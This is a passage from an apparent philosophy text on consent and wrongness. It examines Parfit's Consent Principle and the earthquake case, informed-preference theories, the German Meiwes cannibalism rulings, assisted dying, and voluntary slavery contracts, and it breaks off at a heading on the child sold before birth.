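In these examples, each person mostly faces one other person. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit describes an earthquake that has trapped two strangers, White and Grey, in slowly collapsing wreckage. A rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg.

Nearly everyone thinks the rescuer should save White. But suppose Grey refuses to give up her leg. Parfit considers what he calls the Veto Principle, on which it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they don't consent, or wouldn't consent if they had the chance. Grey's refusal then makes it wrong to save White. White refuses to die for Grey's leg, so saving the leg is wrong too. The rescuer has no permissible option, as in the case of the street with the late party and the tired nurse.

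Parfit thinks the principle also fails in much less dramatic cases. You may marry the person somebody else loves, or advise a publisher to reject a bad book, without the consent of the people you disappoint.

Kleingeld's reading avoids giving Grey a veto, because a rescuer who saves White isn't using Grey. For the same reason, the ban on using people merely as means doesn't help the rescuer choose, so she has to rely on the other half of Kant's formula, the requirement to treat people as ends. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects that if the ban covers only people we use, this requirement should too, and then the formula gives us no duty to help anyone we aren't using. Kleingeld can reply that Kant also describes treating people as ends as promoting their humanity, which we can do without using them.

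Parfit takes "cannot possibly consent" in a more everyday sense. Someone who says she cannot possibly consent to a business proposal is usually able to accept it, but means that she has decisive reasons to refuse. Parfit therefore reads Kant as holding the Consent Principle, according to which it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent.

To apply the principle, we have to know what people have reason to do. Parfit holds that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, not from our desires. Grey has a strong personal reason to keep her leg, because losing it would be bad for her. She also has a strong impartial reason to want White to live, because White's life matters as much as her own and death is a far greater loss than a leg. Parfit thinks we can compare these two kinds of reason only very roughly, so Grey has sufficient reason to choose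 either way. White does not if she is young and can expect a good life, because both kinds of reason then count against dying to save a stranger's leg.

| | Could rationally consent to saving White's life | Could rationally consent to saving Grey's leg |
|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | No |
| Grey | Yes | Yes |

Saving White is the only act to which both could rationally consent, so it is the only act the principle permits. Grey's actual refusal doesn't change this, because she could rationally have consented.

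This verdict depends on Grey's reasons for keeping her leg and her reasons for saving White being only roughly comparable. If her reasons for keeping her leg were definitely stronger, even slightly, she would have most reason to refuse, and the rescuer would again have no permissible option. Parfit says that in a similar choice between avoiding an injury and saving a stranger's life, a person would have sufficient reason to do either, whether the injury was the loss of one finger or of both legs. His argument here requires only that giving up a leg for a stranger is admirable rather than irrational, and many people will agree that it is.

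### Consent given in advance

Ingmar Persson suggested the objection that perhaps nobody could rationally consent to being treated in some way *without their consent*. If so, acting against a person's actual refusal would always violate the Consent Principle, and Grey would regain her veto.

The objection is right about some acts. A rapist can't defend himself by saying that his victim could rationally have agreed to have sex with him. She didn't agree, and that changes what he does to her.

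Parfit responds by revising the principle to ask whether people could rationally have given consent in advance that they couldn't later withdraw. People could seldom rationally agree in advance to sex that they would refuse at the time. Grey, however, could rationally tell the rescuers to save White even if Grey later changes her mind. Stopping halfway might be dangerous, and losing the leg wouldn't be much worse for her just because she regretted the offer.

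We can also apply Parfit's test to Anna, who joined Harris's organ lottery at twenty and changed her mind at thirty, without deciding which of her decisions counts. The test is whether she could rationally have given the doctors permission that she couldn't take back. Parfit's other examples suggest that she could, if five people would otherwise die.

In a variant of the footbridge dilemma, White is standing on a trapdoor in the bridge, and we can save the five people in the train's path only by opening the trapdoor so that she falls in front of the train. Parfit thinks White could rationally jump to save the five, so she could rationally consent to our opening the trapdoor. The Consent Principle therefore permits us to kill her, whether or not she agrees. Parfit allows that killing her may still be wrong, but for a reason the principle doesn't capture. *Parfit Humanity and Consent III* (2011)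 likewise notes that, on his view, people can rationally consent to acts that are wrong.

Many Kantians would say that we use White merely as a means. Parfit thinks we don't, as long as we would never treat her in a way to which she couldn't rationally consent. Someone who seriously limits what he will do to a person doesn't regard her as a mere tool, even if he sets the limit in the wrong place. Parfit's mother once met river bandits in China who, on principle, took only half of anyone's property. They let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Even if they wronged her, they didn't treat her merely as a means.

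He also argues that treating someone merely as a means need not be wrong. In his example, a gangster pays for a coffee only because robbing the seller isn't worth the trouble. The gangster regards the seller much like a vending machine, yet does nothing wrong by paying. Kleingeld can agree that paying is permissible and still condemn the principle the gangster acts on.

The Consent Principle looks weak as an interpretation of Kant. Kleingeld points out that Kant never says we may steal or lie whenever the victim could rationally agree, and that he condemns theft without exception. She adds that other rational-consent readings seem to let us take a rich miser's money for the poor because he ought to help them anyway. Kahn goes further and rejects all three consent readings. The German verb in Kant's sentence about the lender is *einstimmen*, which Kahn would translate as something like "align"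 or "attune". He lists twenty passages where Kant uses the verb or its relatives, and "consent" makes poor sense in most of them.

Kahn may be right about Kant's German, but that wouldn't settle which acts are wrong. Parfit's principle can be good even if Kant didn't hold it. The bridge case shows, however, that the principle forbids much less than the formula of humanity is usually taken to forbid, and many people value Kant's formula because they think it forbids killing White.

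### Principles that everyone could will

Parfit doesn't treat the Consent Principle as the supreme principle of morality. He bases the supreme principle on another of Kant's ideas, that we should act only on principles we could will as universal laws. On his revised version, the Kantian Contractualist Formula, we should all follow the principles that every person could rationally will everybody to accept.

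Parfit arrives at his formula by noticing what goes wrong if each person consults only his own reasons. Suppose a guilty man can stay free by keeping silent while a court convicts an innocent man of his crime. He could rationally will that everybody believe such silence is permissible, because this would spare him years in prison and he is unlikely ever to be the innocent man in such a case. The innocent man could not rationally will it. Parfit's formula therefore asks what *everyone* could rationally will. Scanlon's test also looks for principles acceptable to everybody, but it asks what people could reasonably reject.

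Parfit argued that his formula, Scanlon's test and a form of consequentialism all lead to the same principles. The New York Review of Books reports that he called the result "Kantian rule consequentialism", because it supports the rules that would make things go best if people generally accepted them. The reasoning resembles his treatment of Earthquake. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to will the best rules, including people who will lose something under them, while other rules would impose losses that someone couldn't rationally accept.

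This may disappoint anyone who hoped Kant would provide an alternative to utilitarianism. Gibbard, reviewing *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, observes that many philosophers think Kant's formulas explain our horror at killing a young man for his organs. He adds that, on first inspection, it isn't clear that the formulas exclude utilitarianism.

A different objection uses Parfit's own account of reasons against his formula. Suppose I can spend $200 on an evening out or give it to an aid agency that will save a stranger from blindness. Parfit thinks we often have sufficient reason either to do what is best for ourselves or to do what is impartially best, so I may well have sufficient reason to go out. But the stranger couldn't rationally will a principle that lets me spend the money on myself while he goes blind, so it seems that going out is wrong on Parfit's formula. If I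 give away the $200, I then face the same choice about the next $200.

Many moral theories are demanding, but this is a particular problem for Parfit because he regards what we have reason to do as the more basic question, and thinks that often having decisive reasons to act wrongly would undermine morality. He also seems to object to act consequentialism, the view that we must always do whatever has the best results, on the grounds that we would often have sufficient reasons to disobey it, and the same objection applies to his own formula.

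Parfit accepted that people can sometimes have sufficient reason to act wrongly. This is consistent, and a rare conflict wouldn't weaken his view much, but anyone with money to spare constantly faces choices like the one about the $200. He could avoid the conflict by asking only what the person acting could rationally will. But then he would have to show that the guilty man's impartial reasons to confess outweigh his reasons to stay out of prison. If we knew how those reasons compared, we wouldn't need the formula to work out what the man should do.

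### What Parfit would lose by relying on desires

Parfit's test looks a lot like an informed-preference test. He asks what people could rationally choose "if we knew all the relevant facts". In his example, someone who doesn't know that walnuts would kill him still has a reason to avoid them, just as Lonnie's good includes clear fluids before Lonnie knows he is dehydrated.

The two tests use information differently. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, whereas Parfit asks what the facts give a person sufficient reason to want. Even a fully informed person might not want what they have sufficient reason to want.

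Suppose Grey is a dancer who knows everything about White's life and how frightened White is, and would still choose to keep her own leg. If rational consent means consent that fits her informed desires, she can't rationally consent to losing it. White, who has ordinary desires, can't rationally consent to dying, so the rescuer again acts wrongly whatever she does. Parfit says that anyone who thinks people can rationally consent only to what serves their desires, or only to what is good for them, must reject the Consent Principle.

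Kerstein's work on sharing ends faces a similar problem. He considers the idea that you use someone merely as a means if she can't share your end without thwarting an end of her own that she wouldn't give up. *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009) points out that, on one interpretation of Kant's principle, you wrong your opponent in a tennis tournament by trying to win. She wants first place too, so she can't share your end of getting it. A reasons-based test can allow that she has sufficient reason to accept a fair contest, however much she wants to win.

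If informed desires replaced reasons, a fully informed Caligula could also once again veto any rescue of his victims. Parfit holds that the victims' pain gives Caligula a reason to want it to stop, even if he doesn't care about it. Caligula could therefore rationally consent to the rescue, while his victims could not rationally consent to being tortured.

The change would also matter in the other direction. Suppose White thinks so little of herself that, even with full information, she would give her life to save a stranger's leg. If Grey would accept, both prefer that the rescuer save Grey's leg, and the sufficiency claim implies that doing so isn't wrong. Parfit can say that White lacks sufficient reason to sacrifice so much. Some people will think he fails to respect her choice, and he acknowledges the worry that his principle is too paternalistic in cases that affect only one person.

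A preference theorist can add up preferences instead of requiring everyone's consent. If White's informed preference for living has a strength of 100 and Grey's for keeping her leg has a strength of 30, the rescuer should save White. This gives Parfit's verdict with far fewer assumptions about reasons. But if the rescuer could instead save the legs of four people like Grey, their preferences would total 120, and the rescuer would have to let White die. Under the Consent Principle, each of the four could still rationally consent to the rescuer saving White. The rescuer could let White die only if White could rationally consent to dying to save four strangers' legs, which is much harder to believe than that she could rationally consent to dying to save five strangers' lives.

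Someone who wants to reduce rightness to non-moral facts about what people would prefer can't use Parfit's answer to Caligula, because it relies on facts about what people have reason to want, and Parfit doesn't explain those facts in terms of desire. In *Responses* (2017), he even allows reasons that don't correspond to any particular person's loss. An energy policy might greatly lower the quality of life in future centuries without being worse for anyone who then lives, because a different policy would have led to different people being born. He thinks we could reasonably reject a principle because things would go much worse in this way.

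The appeal to consent may also be unnecessary. If White couldn't rationally accept dying because death is so much worse than the loss of Grey's leg, the rescuer could apparently just compare the two losses and save White. Enoch raised a similar worry about Ruth's hypothetical consent. Parfit thinks his principle is most useful when many people's interests conflict, because applying it means asking whether each of them could accept what we do. Used this way, the principle helps us find out what people's reasons support. On Parfit's account, informed people's agreement doesn't make an act right. They could rationally agree to it because of facts about what is at stake for each of them, and those facts would give them the same reasons even if nobody wanted to act on them.

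## The Rotenburg killing: informed consent to be killed

In Parfit's earthquake, White and Grey both want to keep what they stand to lose. Preference-based theories face a different test when someone in no danger asks another person to kill him. German courts have judged two such cases. In the better known one, Armin Meiwes, a computer technician from Rotenburg, advertised online for a man willing to be killed and eaten.

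### What Bernd Brandes agreed to

Bernd Brandes, an engineer from Berlin, contacted Meiwes in February 2001. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2005), summarised the facts. Meiwes had fantasised since boyhood about eating someone to keep that person with him for ever. Brandes had an extreme form of sexual masochism and wanted someone to amputate his penis, expecting this to give him the greatest possible pleasure. He didn't care what happened to him afterwards, and was willing to die. The two men agreed by email to satisfy each other's wishes.

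Brandes travelled to Meiwes's house on 9 March but decided that afternoon to go home. Meiwes tried to talk him into staying, failed, and drove him to the station, where Brandes changed his mind again. Early that evening Meiwes carried out the amputation, but Brandes didn't feel the pleasure he had hoped for. He still kept to the plan, telling Meiwes to stab him once he was unconscious and forbidding him to call a doctor. Brandes lost consciousness at about four in the morning, and Meiwes then killed him.

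Brandes's willingness mattered to Meiwes, who wanted only volunteers. When other men later came to his house and asked him to stop, he stopped at once. But the judges thought he cared only about formal agreement.

### The rulings

None of the courts thought Brandes's agreement made the killing lawful, but they disagreed about which crime it was. German law has a separate offence of killing on request, with a maximum sentence of five years. DW's *Cannibal Convicted of Manslaughter* (2004) reports that Meiwes's lawyer argued for a sentence within that limit. The trial judges in Kassel refused because Meiwes had killed to fulfil his own wishes, not because Brandes asked him to. In January 2004 they convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to eight and a half years.

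In April 2005 the BGH agreed that this was not killing on request, but ordered a retrial. A killing counts as murder in German law if the killer acts for sexual gratification or in order to commit another crime, and the BGH thought the Kassel court had not examined either possibility properly. The other crime here was disturbing the peace of the dead. The Kassel judges had reasoned that Meiwes didn't insult Brandes by doing to his body what Brandes had agreed to. The BGH answered that the law also protects the public's feelings about the dead, and that Brandes couldn't consent on the public's behalf.

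In May 2006 a court in Frankfurt convicted Meiwes of murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment. He complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to take up the complaint (BVerfG 2008). According to its decision, the Frankfurt judges gave Brandes's agreement some weight and therefore did not find Meiwes's guilt particularly grave. Such a finding would have made parole harder to get.

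The second case concerns a police officer in Saxony who killed a 59-year-old man in November 2013. The victim had been looking online since at least 2011 for someone to kill and eat him. He pressed for a meeting and was more determined than the officer, who had already turned down another volunteer as too young to die. A court in Dresden convicted the officer of murder but sentenced him to about eight and a half years, reasoning that killing someone at his own wish is fundamentally different from killing him against his will.

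In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2018) changed the sentence to life. The judges allowed that exceptional circumstances, such as great despair or deep pity, might justify a milder sentence for murder. But they held that the victim's consent was not such a circumstance, and that consent can make an intentional killing less serious only under the narrow rule on killing on request. Still, they too ruled out particularly grave guilt because the victim had approved of what the officer did.

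These rulings depend heavily on the killers' motives, which matter much less to a preference theorist. If Brandes's informed preferences made killing him right, it was right whether Meiwes did it as a favour or for his own pleasure.

If the killing was wrong, there are three ways to explain why Brandes's consent didn't make it right. The consent may have been invalid, it may have been valid but outweighed by something else, or it may have meant that Brandes himself had no complaint even though the killing was still wrong. Someone could instead argue that the consent made the killing permissible and that our revulsion misleads us.

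### Whether the consent was valid

The Kassel judges found that Brandes's illness kept him from fully and rationally grasping what it meant to let Meiwes kill him. The prosecutor went further, saying that Brandes could not think rationally. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Retrial for German killer cannibal* (2005), the trial judge called the two men "psychologically sick people who found each other". The higher court left open whether the consent was valid, because its ruling didn't depend on the answer.

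If the only evidence that Brandes couldn't think rationally is that he wanted to die like this, we are calling his wish irrational because of what he wanted. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce rightness to informed preference. She would be saying that the killing was wrong because the wish was irrational, and that the wish was irrational because such a death is a terrible thing to want. The badness of the death would then explain why the killing was wrong, and the preferences would explain nothing. Parfit can criticise the wish in this way because he thinks there are facts about what is worth wanting that don't depend on what anyone prefers.

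To avoid the circle, we have to find fault with how Brandes reached his decision. In *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* (2020), a ruling on assisted suicide, Germany's constitutional court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht) later described what a free decision to die requires. The person must be able to form his will without the influence of an acute psychological disorder. He must know the relevant facts, including the alternatives to dying. Nobody may put undue pressure on him, and his decision must be fairly lasting and stable. None of these conditions concerns his reasons for wanting to die.

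Brandes's decision does badly by these standards. He was wrong about what the amputation would feel like. He expected so much from it that he hardly considered what would follow, which would be a failure of imagination in any plan. He changed his mind twice in one day, and the person who tried to persuade him to stay wanted him dead.

The condition about psychological disorders could make the account circular again. Psychiatrists diagnose extreme masochism partly from what a person wants, so the diagnosis can't by itself show that the want is defective. A disorder also doesn't always take away someone's ability to decide. Experts told the constitutional judges that about 90% of people who kill themselves have a psychological condition, but that depression limits the capacity to consent in only about 20% to 25%. So we have to show that the illness interfered with Brandes's thinking, as the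 Kassel judges believed it did.

A preference theorist can accept this explanation. Brandes-Plus, the fully informed version of Brandes, knows that the amputation will bring no pleasure. If Brandes accepted death only to get that pleasure, Brandes-Plus has no reason to want him to die. The BGH understood Brandes this way, holding that being killed was never his aim.

The evidence is less clear than that. In an email that DW quotes from the trial, Brandes wrote that there was no way back for him, "only forwards, through your teeth". He also refused a doctor after he had learned that the pleasure he expected would not come. But he was badly injured by then, so we can infer little from his refusal about what he would have chosen at the station if he had known this.

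Brandes is therefore a poor counterexample to the sufficiency claim. The man in Saxony is a better one, because he had wanted the same thing for at least two years and pursued it himself, and the judges didn't base their ruling on any defect in his consent. But we don't know what he would have wanted with full information.

For a cleaner test, suppose a man named Karl has wanted for twenty years to have someone kill and eat him. He knows everything relevant about this and about the other lives he could lead, he reasons well, and he is calm. He has no family or friends, nobody will ever find out, and his killer will never look for another victim. Nothing in the definition of an informed preference rules Karl out, so a theorist who says that information would change his mind is making a prediction about psychology.

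### What might outweigh the consent

Killing Brandes affected other people. He had a partner, to whom Meiwes later apologised, according to DW's *German Cannibal Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2006). Meiwes also kept looking for victims and intended to use his film of the killing to attract them. A utilitarian can count all of this against the killing, even if Brandes's consent was valid. A preference theorist can do the same, because the sufficiency claim doesn't cover the killing if Brandes's partner, with full information, would have wanted him to live.

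Utilitarians disagree about how to count what Brandes lost. Suppose that with treatment he would have lived another thirty years, each containing 10 units of happiness. A utilitarian who values only happiness counts a loss of 300 units, whether or not Brandes wanted those years. If the killing gave the two men 50 units of satisfaction between them, then on this view it did far more harm than good. A preference utilitarian can count the lost years only if Brandes would have wanted them if he had been fully informed.

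The two kinds of utilitarian may therefore disagree about Karl. If he would have been happy for another thirty years, the first still has a strong objection to killing him. The second doesn't, because Karl knows exactly how happy he would be and still prefers to die. Nobody else loses anything, so she has nothing to weigh against what Karl and his killer want.

She might appeal to public horror, since many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones, as they did in the arena. But by that reasoning, a harmless religious practice would also be wrong if enough people detested it. When people are horrified because they believe the killing was wrong, the appeal is also circular, as it was with Bob and the medicine. And there is no public horror to appeal to in Karl's case, because nobody knows about him.

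A utilitarian can still support a law against killing people who consent. Courts can't easily tell someone like Karl from someone like Brandes, especially when the only surviving witness is the killer. If judges accepted consent as a defence, people like Meiwes would have reason to look for lonely or ill people and persuade them to agree. This seems a good argument for the law, but it implies that Karl's killer merely broke a useful rule. Most people who condemn the killing think he did something much worse.

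### Duties that consent cannot waive

An old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, holds that nobody wrongs a person by doing what she has consented to. Ersoy Yılmaz (2018) writes in *Issue of Consent as a Defence of Deliberate Killing in English Law* that the maxim once left people free to consent to almost anything. In the seventeenth century, English law began to treat crimes as offences against the state as well as the victim, and the victim's consent lost much of its force.

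Ersoy Yılmaz doesn't think the state's interest is a good enough reason to ignore consent. She argues instead that a killer violates both the victim's rights and the victim's dignity. Victims can waive their rights, but a killer who treats them as a mere means still violates their dignity. On this view, Brandes himself had no grounds for complaint, but killing him was still wrong. She thinks mercy killing can respect a person's dignity but killing for gratification can't, and that consent to being killed for gratification should not be even a partial defence.

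Her conclusion is stricter than her argument supports. If consent removes one of two wrongs, we would expect the killing to be less serious. The American legal scholar Vera Bergelson, whom she discusses, would accept rational and voluntary consent as at least a partial defence. The German judges who declined to find particularly grave guilt also seem to have thought that consent made the killings somewhat less bad.

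Kantians have tried to explain why consent doesn't make every act permissible. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, distinguishes duties that are sensitive to consent from duties that aren't. If I lend you my car, I release you from your duty not to take it. But Fahmy argues that I can't release you from some duties, including a duty not to kill me for your own purposes.

Fahmy identifies these duties using the legal philosopher Victor Tadros's idea that if it would be wrong for me to do something to myself for a certain purpose, it is also wrong for you to do it to me for that purpose, even if I agree. Kant held that our dignity comes from our capacity for morality, which we destroy if we kill ourselves. Fahmy infers that I may not kill myself just to achieve some optional aim, and that nobody else may kill me for such an aim, even if I consent. Kant also thought that consent could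 not make someone a slave.

Fahmy makes a similar argument about disrespect. Kant thought we have a duty not to be servile, so we can't give others permission to treat us as worth less than they are. In the case against Meiwes, the Frankfurt judges held that eating a human being puts him on a level with farm animals, and Fahmy could say that Brandes had no power to permit this.

Kleingeld holds that whether someone is used merely as a means depends on their actual consent. On this account, Meiwes may not have used Brandes merely as a means if Brandes's consent was genuine and Meiwes would have stopped on principle without it. Fahmy thinks an account with this kind of result misses an important way of using people wrongly. Kleingeld could answer that Kant's formula also requires treating people as ends, and that killing someone for pleasure fails to do this. Either way, the killing is wrong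 for a reason that Brandes's consent doesn't affect.

The argument from duties to oneself depends on the claim that suicide is always wrong when it serves an optional aim, which many people don't believe. The step from what I may do to myself to what you may do to me is also doubtful. Suppose I owe it to myself not to waste a talent for the violin. If I ask a friend to take my violin away for good, I may fail in that duty, but my friend doesn't seem to wrong me by taking it.

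Someone who thinks that rightness consists in informed preferences can't use this explanation. Once everyone affected prefers that Karl die, her view leaves no other fact for the wrongness of killing him to consist in. An ideal observer could still disapprove, but Firth's needn't, and adding a trait that makes him disapprove again invites the charge that the observer's traits were chosen to produce the desired verdict.

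### Accepting the killing

While Meiwes was on trial, City Journal's *The Case for Cannibalism* presented the killing as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the view that individual desire alone determines what a society should permit. Meiwes and the man he killed both got what they wanted, so the article challenges anyone who holds that view to explain what was wrong with the killing.

A libertarian can answer that the killing wasn't wrong, provided Brandes's consent was valid. On this view, his life belonged to him, and he could give it away as he could his house. The law professor Charles Reid, in *The Weigh-In*, finds some of the libertarian commentary on the case reasonable but rejects its conclusion. He argues that Mill's defence of liberty assumed a civilised society whose members share ideals of altruism, decency and respect for others, and that cannibalism is incompatible with them. Mill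 may have agreed, but Reid's argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that those ideals should limit what two adults do in private.

Libertarians and preference theorists can both accept Karl's death, but for different reasons. A libertarian can accept it because Karl actually gave permission and had the right to give it. Suppose Karl understands what he is agreeing to, but would prefer to live if he were fully informed. The libertarian can still say that the killer does nothing wrong, while a preference theorist who judges by informed preferences has to say that killing Karl is bad for him. Now suppose instead that Karl refuses, but would want to die if he were fully informed. The libertarian forbids the killing, while the preference theorist has the same problem she had with Clara's operation.

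If Karl agrees to be killed and would still agree with full information, anyone who holds the sufficiency claim has to say that killing him isn't wrong. They can try to explain why it seems wrong. One explanation is that it is useful to be horrified by such requests, because nearly everyone who makes them is ill, misinformed or under pressure. We may also be reacting to the killer, since a man who enjoys killing is dangerous and has a bad character even when a particular killing is permissible.

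This point has some merit. We find it hard to imagine Karl without suspecting that he has overlooked something, and a reaction based on that suspicion isn't a reaction to Karl as described. But many people will still think the killing is wrong after setting that suspicion aside. Railton holds that no single clash of this kind refutes a definition of rightness. Even if he is right, this clash counts against the definition more than one over a trivial matter would.

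### Comparing assisted dying

Many people who condemn Meiwes think a doctor may help a suffering patient to die. Both Brandes and the patient say they want to die, so consent alone can't explain why people judge the two cases differently.

The 2020 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court makes the comparison harder. The court struck down a 2015 law that made it a crime to offer assisted suicide as a professional service. It held that people have a right to end their own lives and to accept help from anyone willing to give it. The right isn't limited to people who are ill, and a person who freely decides to die doesn't have to justify the decision. The court said that the decision can't be assessed by religious teaching, social norms or "considerations of objective rationality". It also said that legislators may not ban assisted suicide merely because most people disapprove of it.

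They based this right on human dignity, and rejected the argument that people who kill themselves give up their dignity. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice had used dignity for nearly the opposite purpose, holding that slaughtering a person on camera violates the dignity of humankind, which no individual can waive. The two rulings are legally compatible, because one concerned help with suicide and the other concerned what Meiwes did to Brandes's body, which was his reason for killing him. But a philosopher who says that dignity prevents Karl from consenting to his death must explain why it doesn't also prevent the patient from consenting to hers.

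One possible difference is who performs the final act. Someone who takes a lethal drug herself can change her mind until the last moment, whereas Brandes was unconscious when Meiwes stabbed him. Reid believes that if Brandes had killed himself without direct help, Meiwes would at most have committed a minor offence against the corpse. We have better evidence of what a person wants when she performs the final act herself. But this doesn't distinguish Meiwes from doctors in the Netherlands and Belgium, who may end a patient's life at her request under certain conditions. Nor would it matter much in Karl's case, because we have assumed that his wishes are certain.

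Another possible difference is that Meiwes wanted Brandes to die. The constitutional judges accepted that legislators may worry about people who assist suicides and have their own interest in seeing them completed. Such a person may ignore doubts or pressure somebody who is wavering, as Meiwes did when he tried to stop Brandes from leaving. Again, this is a good reason to distrust Brandes's consent but not Karl's.

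The most natural difference is that the patient has a good reason to die. Dutch law requires unbearable suffering with no other acceptable solution, and Oregon requires a terminal illness likely to cause death within six months. Ersoy Yılmaz relies on a similar difference when she says mercy killing respects dignity. Fahmy points out that Kant left open whether a man with incurable rabies may kill himself before he goes mad and harms others. She thinks a Kantian could accept some assisted deaths where the patient is about to lose the capacities that give her dignity. That argument wouldn't cover a patient who faces ten years of pain but will keep a clear mind.

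All these answers involve judging a wish to die by the reasons behind it. The constitutional judges barred the state from doing this, but they were limiting its power, not claiming that every reason for dying is equally good. They also held that nobody can be obliged to assist in a suicide. Someone can agree with them and still think that Karl's wish is terrible and that a decent person would refuse to carry it out.

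A preference theorist can treat the two cases consistently by asking whether each person would still want to die if fully informed. She has good reason to be cautious about both. Experts told the constitutional judges that wishes to die often rest on misconceptions, and that many people withdraw them after learning about the alternatives. Of those who survive an unpremeditated suicide attempt, 80% to 90% later consider it a mistake. A patient who knows what treatment can offer, and has wanted to die for months because of pain that nobody can relieve, may well pass the test that Brandes seems to fail. But Karl passes it too, so the theorist has to say that his killer does no more wrong than the patient's doctor.

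## The slavery contract and the child sold before birth: approval before and after the act

Unlike Karl, who will never regret his decision because he will be dead, someone who sells himself into slavery may have decades to regret it. Suppose Daniel, at twenty-five, signs a contract to obey a rich man for the rest of his life in exchange for £500,000, which he gives to his parents. Nobody has threatened or deceived him. At thirty-five he hates his life and wants to leave, but his owner points to the contract.

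Shentrup's version of the sufficiency claim asks whether people would choose an outcome with full information and would still choose it in hindsight. Daniel approves before the act but not after. A child whose parents conceive him in order to sell him can't agree beforehand, because he doesn't exist yet, but he may later be glad that they did it.

### Mill's objection to selling oneself

Mill thought society should leave people alone in whatever concerns only themselves, yet in *On Liberty* (1859) he approves of treating slavery contracts as void. Part of his argument is that we normally take a person's choice as evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. An employee who could resign but keeps coming to work provides new evidence of this every day. Daniel provided it once, but since he can't leave, his staying adds no more.

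Mill also argues that we let people make their own choices out of consideration for their liberty. Daniel's choice defeats that purpose because he gives up all later use of his liberty. Mill thinks a principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

A preference theorist can accept the point about evidence, though it matters less if we already know what Daniel would want with full information. The point about liberty is harder for her to accept, since it favors protecting Daniel's freedom even if he would rather not have it. It may also rule out too much, because a man who kills himself gives up all his future liberty too. Mill could reply that suicide leaves no one to be held against his will, whereas Daniel's owner will use the contract to overrule him for decades.

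If that is the objection, the wrong lies more in holding Daniel to the contract than in signing it. If his owner let him leave whenever he asked, Daniel would have an unusually demanding job. Mill applies the idea well beyond slavery. He doubts that any agreement should be impossible to withdraw from, except those about money or its equivalent, though someone who withdraws may still owe something to those who relied on him.

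### Nozick, Feinberg and the authority of the earlier self

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed, writing that he believed a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery (quoted in Ellerman 2024). The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls it incoherent to combine slavery with rights as strict as Nozick's, and reads his story about people who sell off shares in their rights as an allegory of how states gain power. That reading of the story may be correct, but Nozick's statement about slavery is explicit.

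Daniel's change of mind wouldn't release him on Nozick's view. Feser (2011) explains that, for Nozick, someone who bitterly regrets taking a job must still do what he agreed to, though libertarians disagree about whether anyone can sign away control over his whole life. *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) defends such contracts by arguing that people can waive their right against enslavement.

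Joel Feinberg is closer to Nozick than one might expect. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he admits that he prefers to read Mill as giving each person an absolute right to choose for himself, even badly. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's later view that the criminal law may stop someone from harming himself alone when his choice isn't voluntary enough. Pressure, haste, strong emotion and factual mistakes all make a choice less voluntary, and the graver and more permanent the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. Daniel's choice would therefore have to be highly voluntary, but if it were, Feinberg's principle would let him give up even his right to make later decisions.

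Later regret doesn't change this. Arneson describes young people who know that older smokers tend to wish they had never started, but who smoke anyway because it suits their self-image. On Feinberg's view, their future regret gives the law no reason to stop them, because a person's present self has authority over her future. Someone who accepts the standard could still support a law against enforcing any slavery contract, because courts would find it hard to tell whether a person like Daniel had met it.

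Arneson thinks Feinberg puts too much weight on voluntariness. An unlucky person can make a long series of highly voluntary choices that all end in disaster, and Arneson thinks it is sometimes right to step in.

### Whether full information about regret settles it

An informed-preference theorist may still have to choose between the two Daniels even if both are fully informed. The younger Daniel would know exactly how he will feel at thirty-five, and that would surely stop most people from signing. But he could still think his parents' comfort is worth the misery, while the older Daniel, who knows the same facts, thinks it isn't. They would then disagree about what matters, and more information about the regret won't tell us which of them to follow.

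Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives us a reason not to follow the younger Daniel automatically. He describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. The boy hardly cares, because he doesn't identify with the old man he will become. Parfit argues that our future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", and concludes that if it would be wrong to treat another person in some way, we shouldn't treat our own future selves that way either. The older Daniel then counts as someone the contract affects, so the sufficiency claim doesn't apply to the contract if he is informed and refuses it.

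Kinsella (2013), in *Stephan Kinsella vs. Walter Block on Voluntary Slavery*, sides with the older Daniel more directly. If a girl tells her boyfriend that he may kiss her whenever he likes, he can assume tomorrow that she still agrees. But if she says no, her refusal is better evidence of what she wants than her earlier prediction.

That is right about kisses, but nobody could borrow money if a later refusal always cancelled the earlier promise. Alexander (2010), in *Voluntary Enslavement*, points out that every contract carries the risk of regret, and doubts that this risk justifies refusing to enforce long-term agreements to serve someone. Kinsella could answer, much as Mill might, that a debt concerns money, whereas Daniel's contract concerns his body and his labour. This distinction is natural, but it depends on what Daniel promised, not on how strongly he prefers anything at either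 age.

We could require both Daniels to approve, as Shentrup's test seems to. The contract then passes only if Daniel would never regret it, and when the two disagree we still don't know whom to follow. Adding up their preferences gives an answer, but a peculiar one, because whether Daniel's owner may keep him would depend on his life expectancy. Suppose the younger Daniel's wish to help his parents has a strength of 60, and the older Daniel's wish to leave has a strength of 3 for each remaining year. The older Daniel's wish prevails by 120 to 60 if he has forty years left, but is outweighed by 60 to 45 if he has fifteen.

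*Voluntary Slavery* accepts fixed-term slavery contracts but rejects lifelong ones, because people have to discover by trial and error what sort of life will fulfil them, and they can be wrong. This is an excellent reason for real people to keep a way out, but an idealised Daniel has nothing left to discover. If he would still sign, a theorist who judges the contract by his preferences can't use human fallibility to explain why it is wrong.

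Fahmy points out that Kant denied that consent could make anyone a slave. In another chapter, Ellerman (2024) argues that any practice that treats a person as a non-person violates inalienable rights, which people can't give up even by consenting. He compares slavery contracts to coverture, the form of marriage in which a wife's legal identity merged into her husband's. Democratic countries abolished coverture even though wives had agreed to marry. On this view, we needn't find out whether Daniel regrets anything.

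### The child who would not otherwise exist

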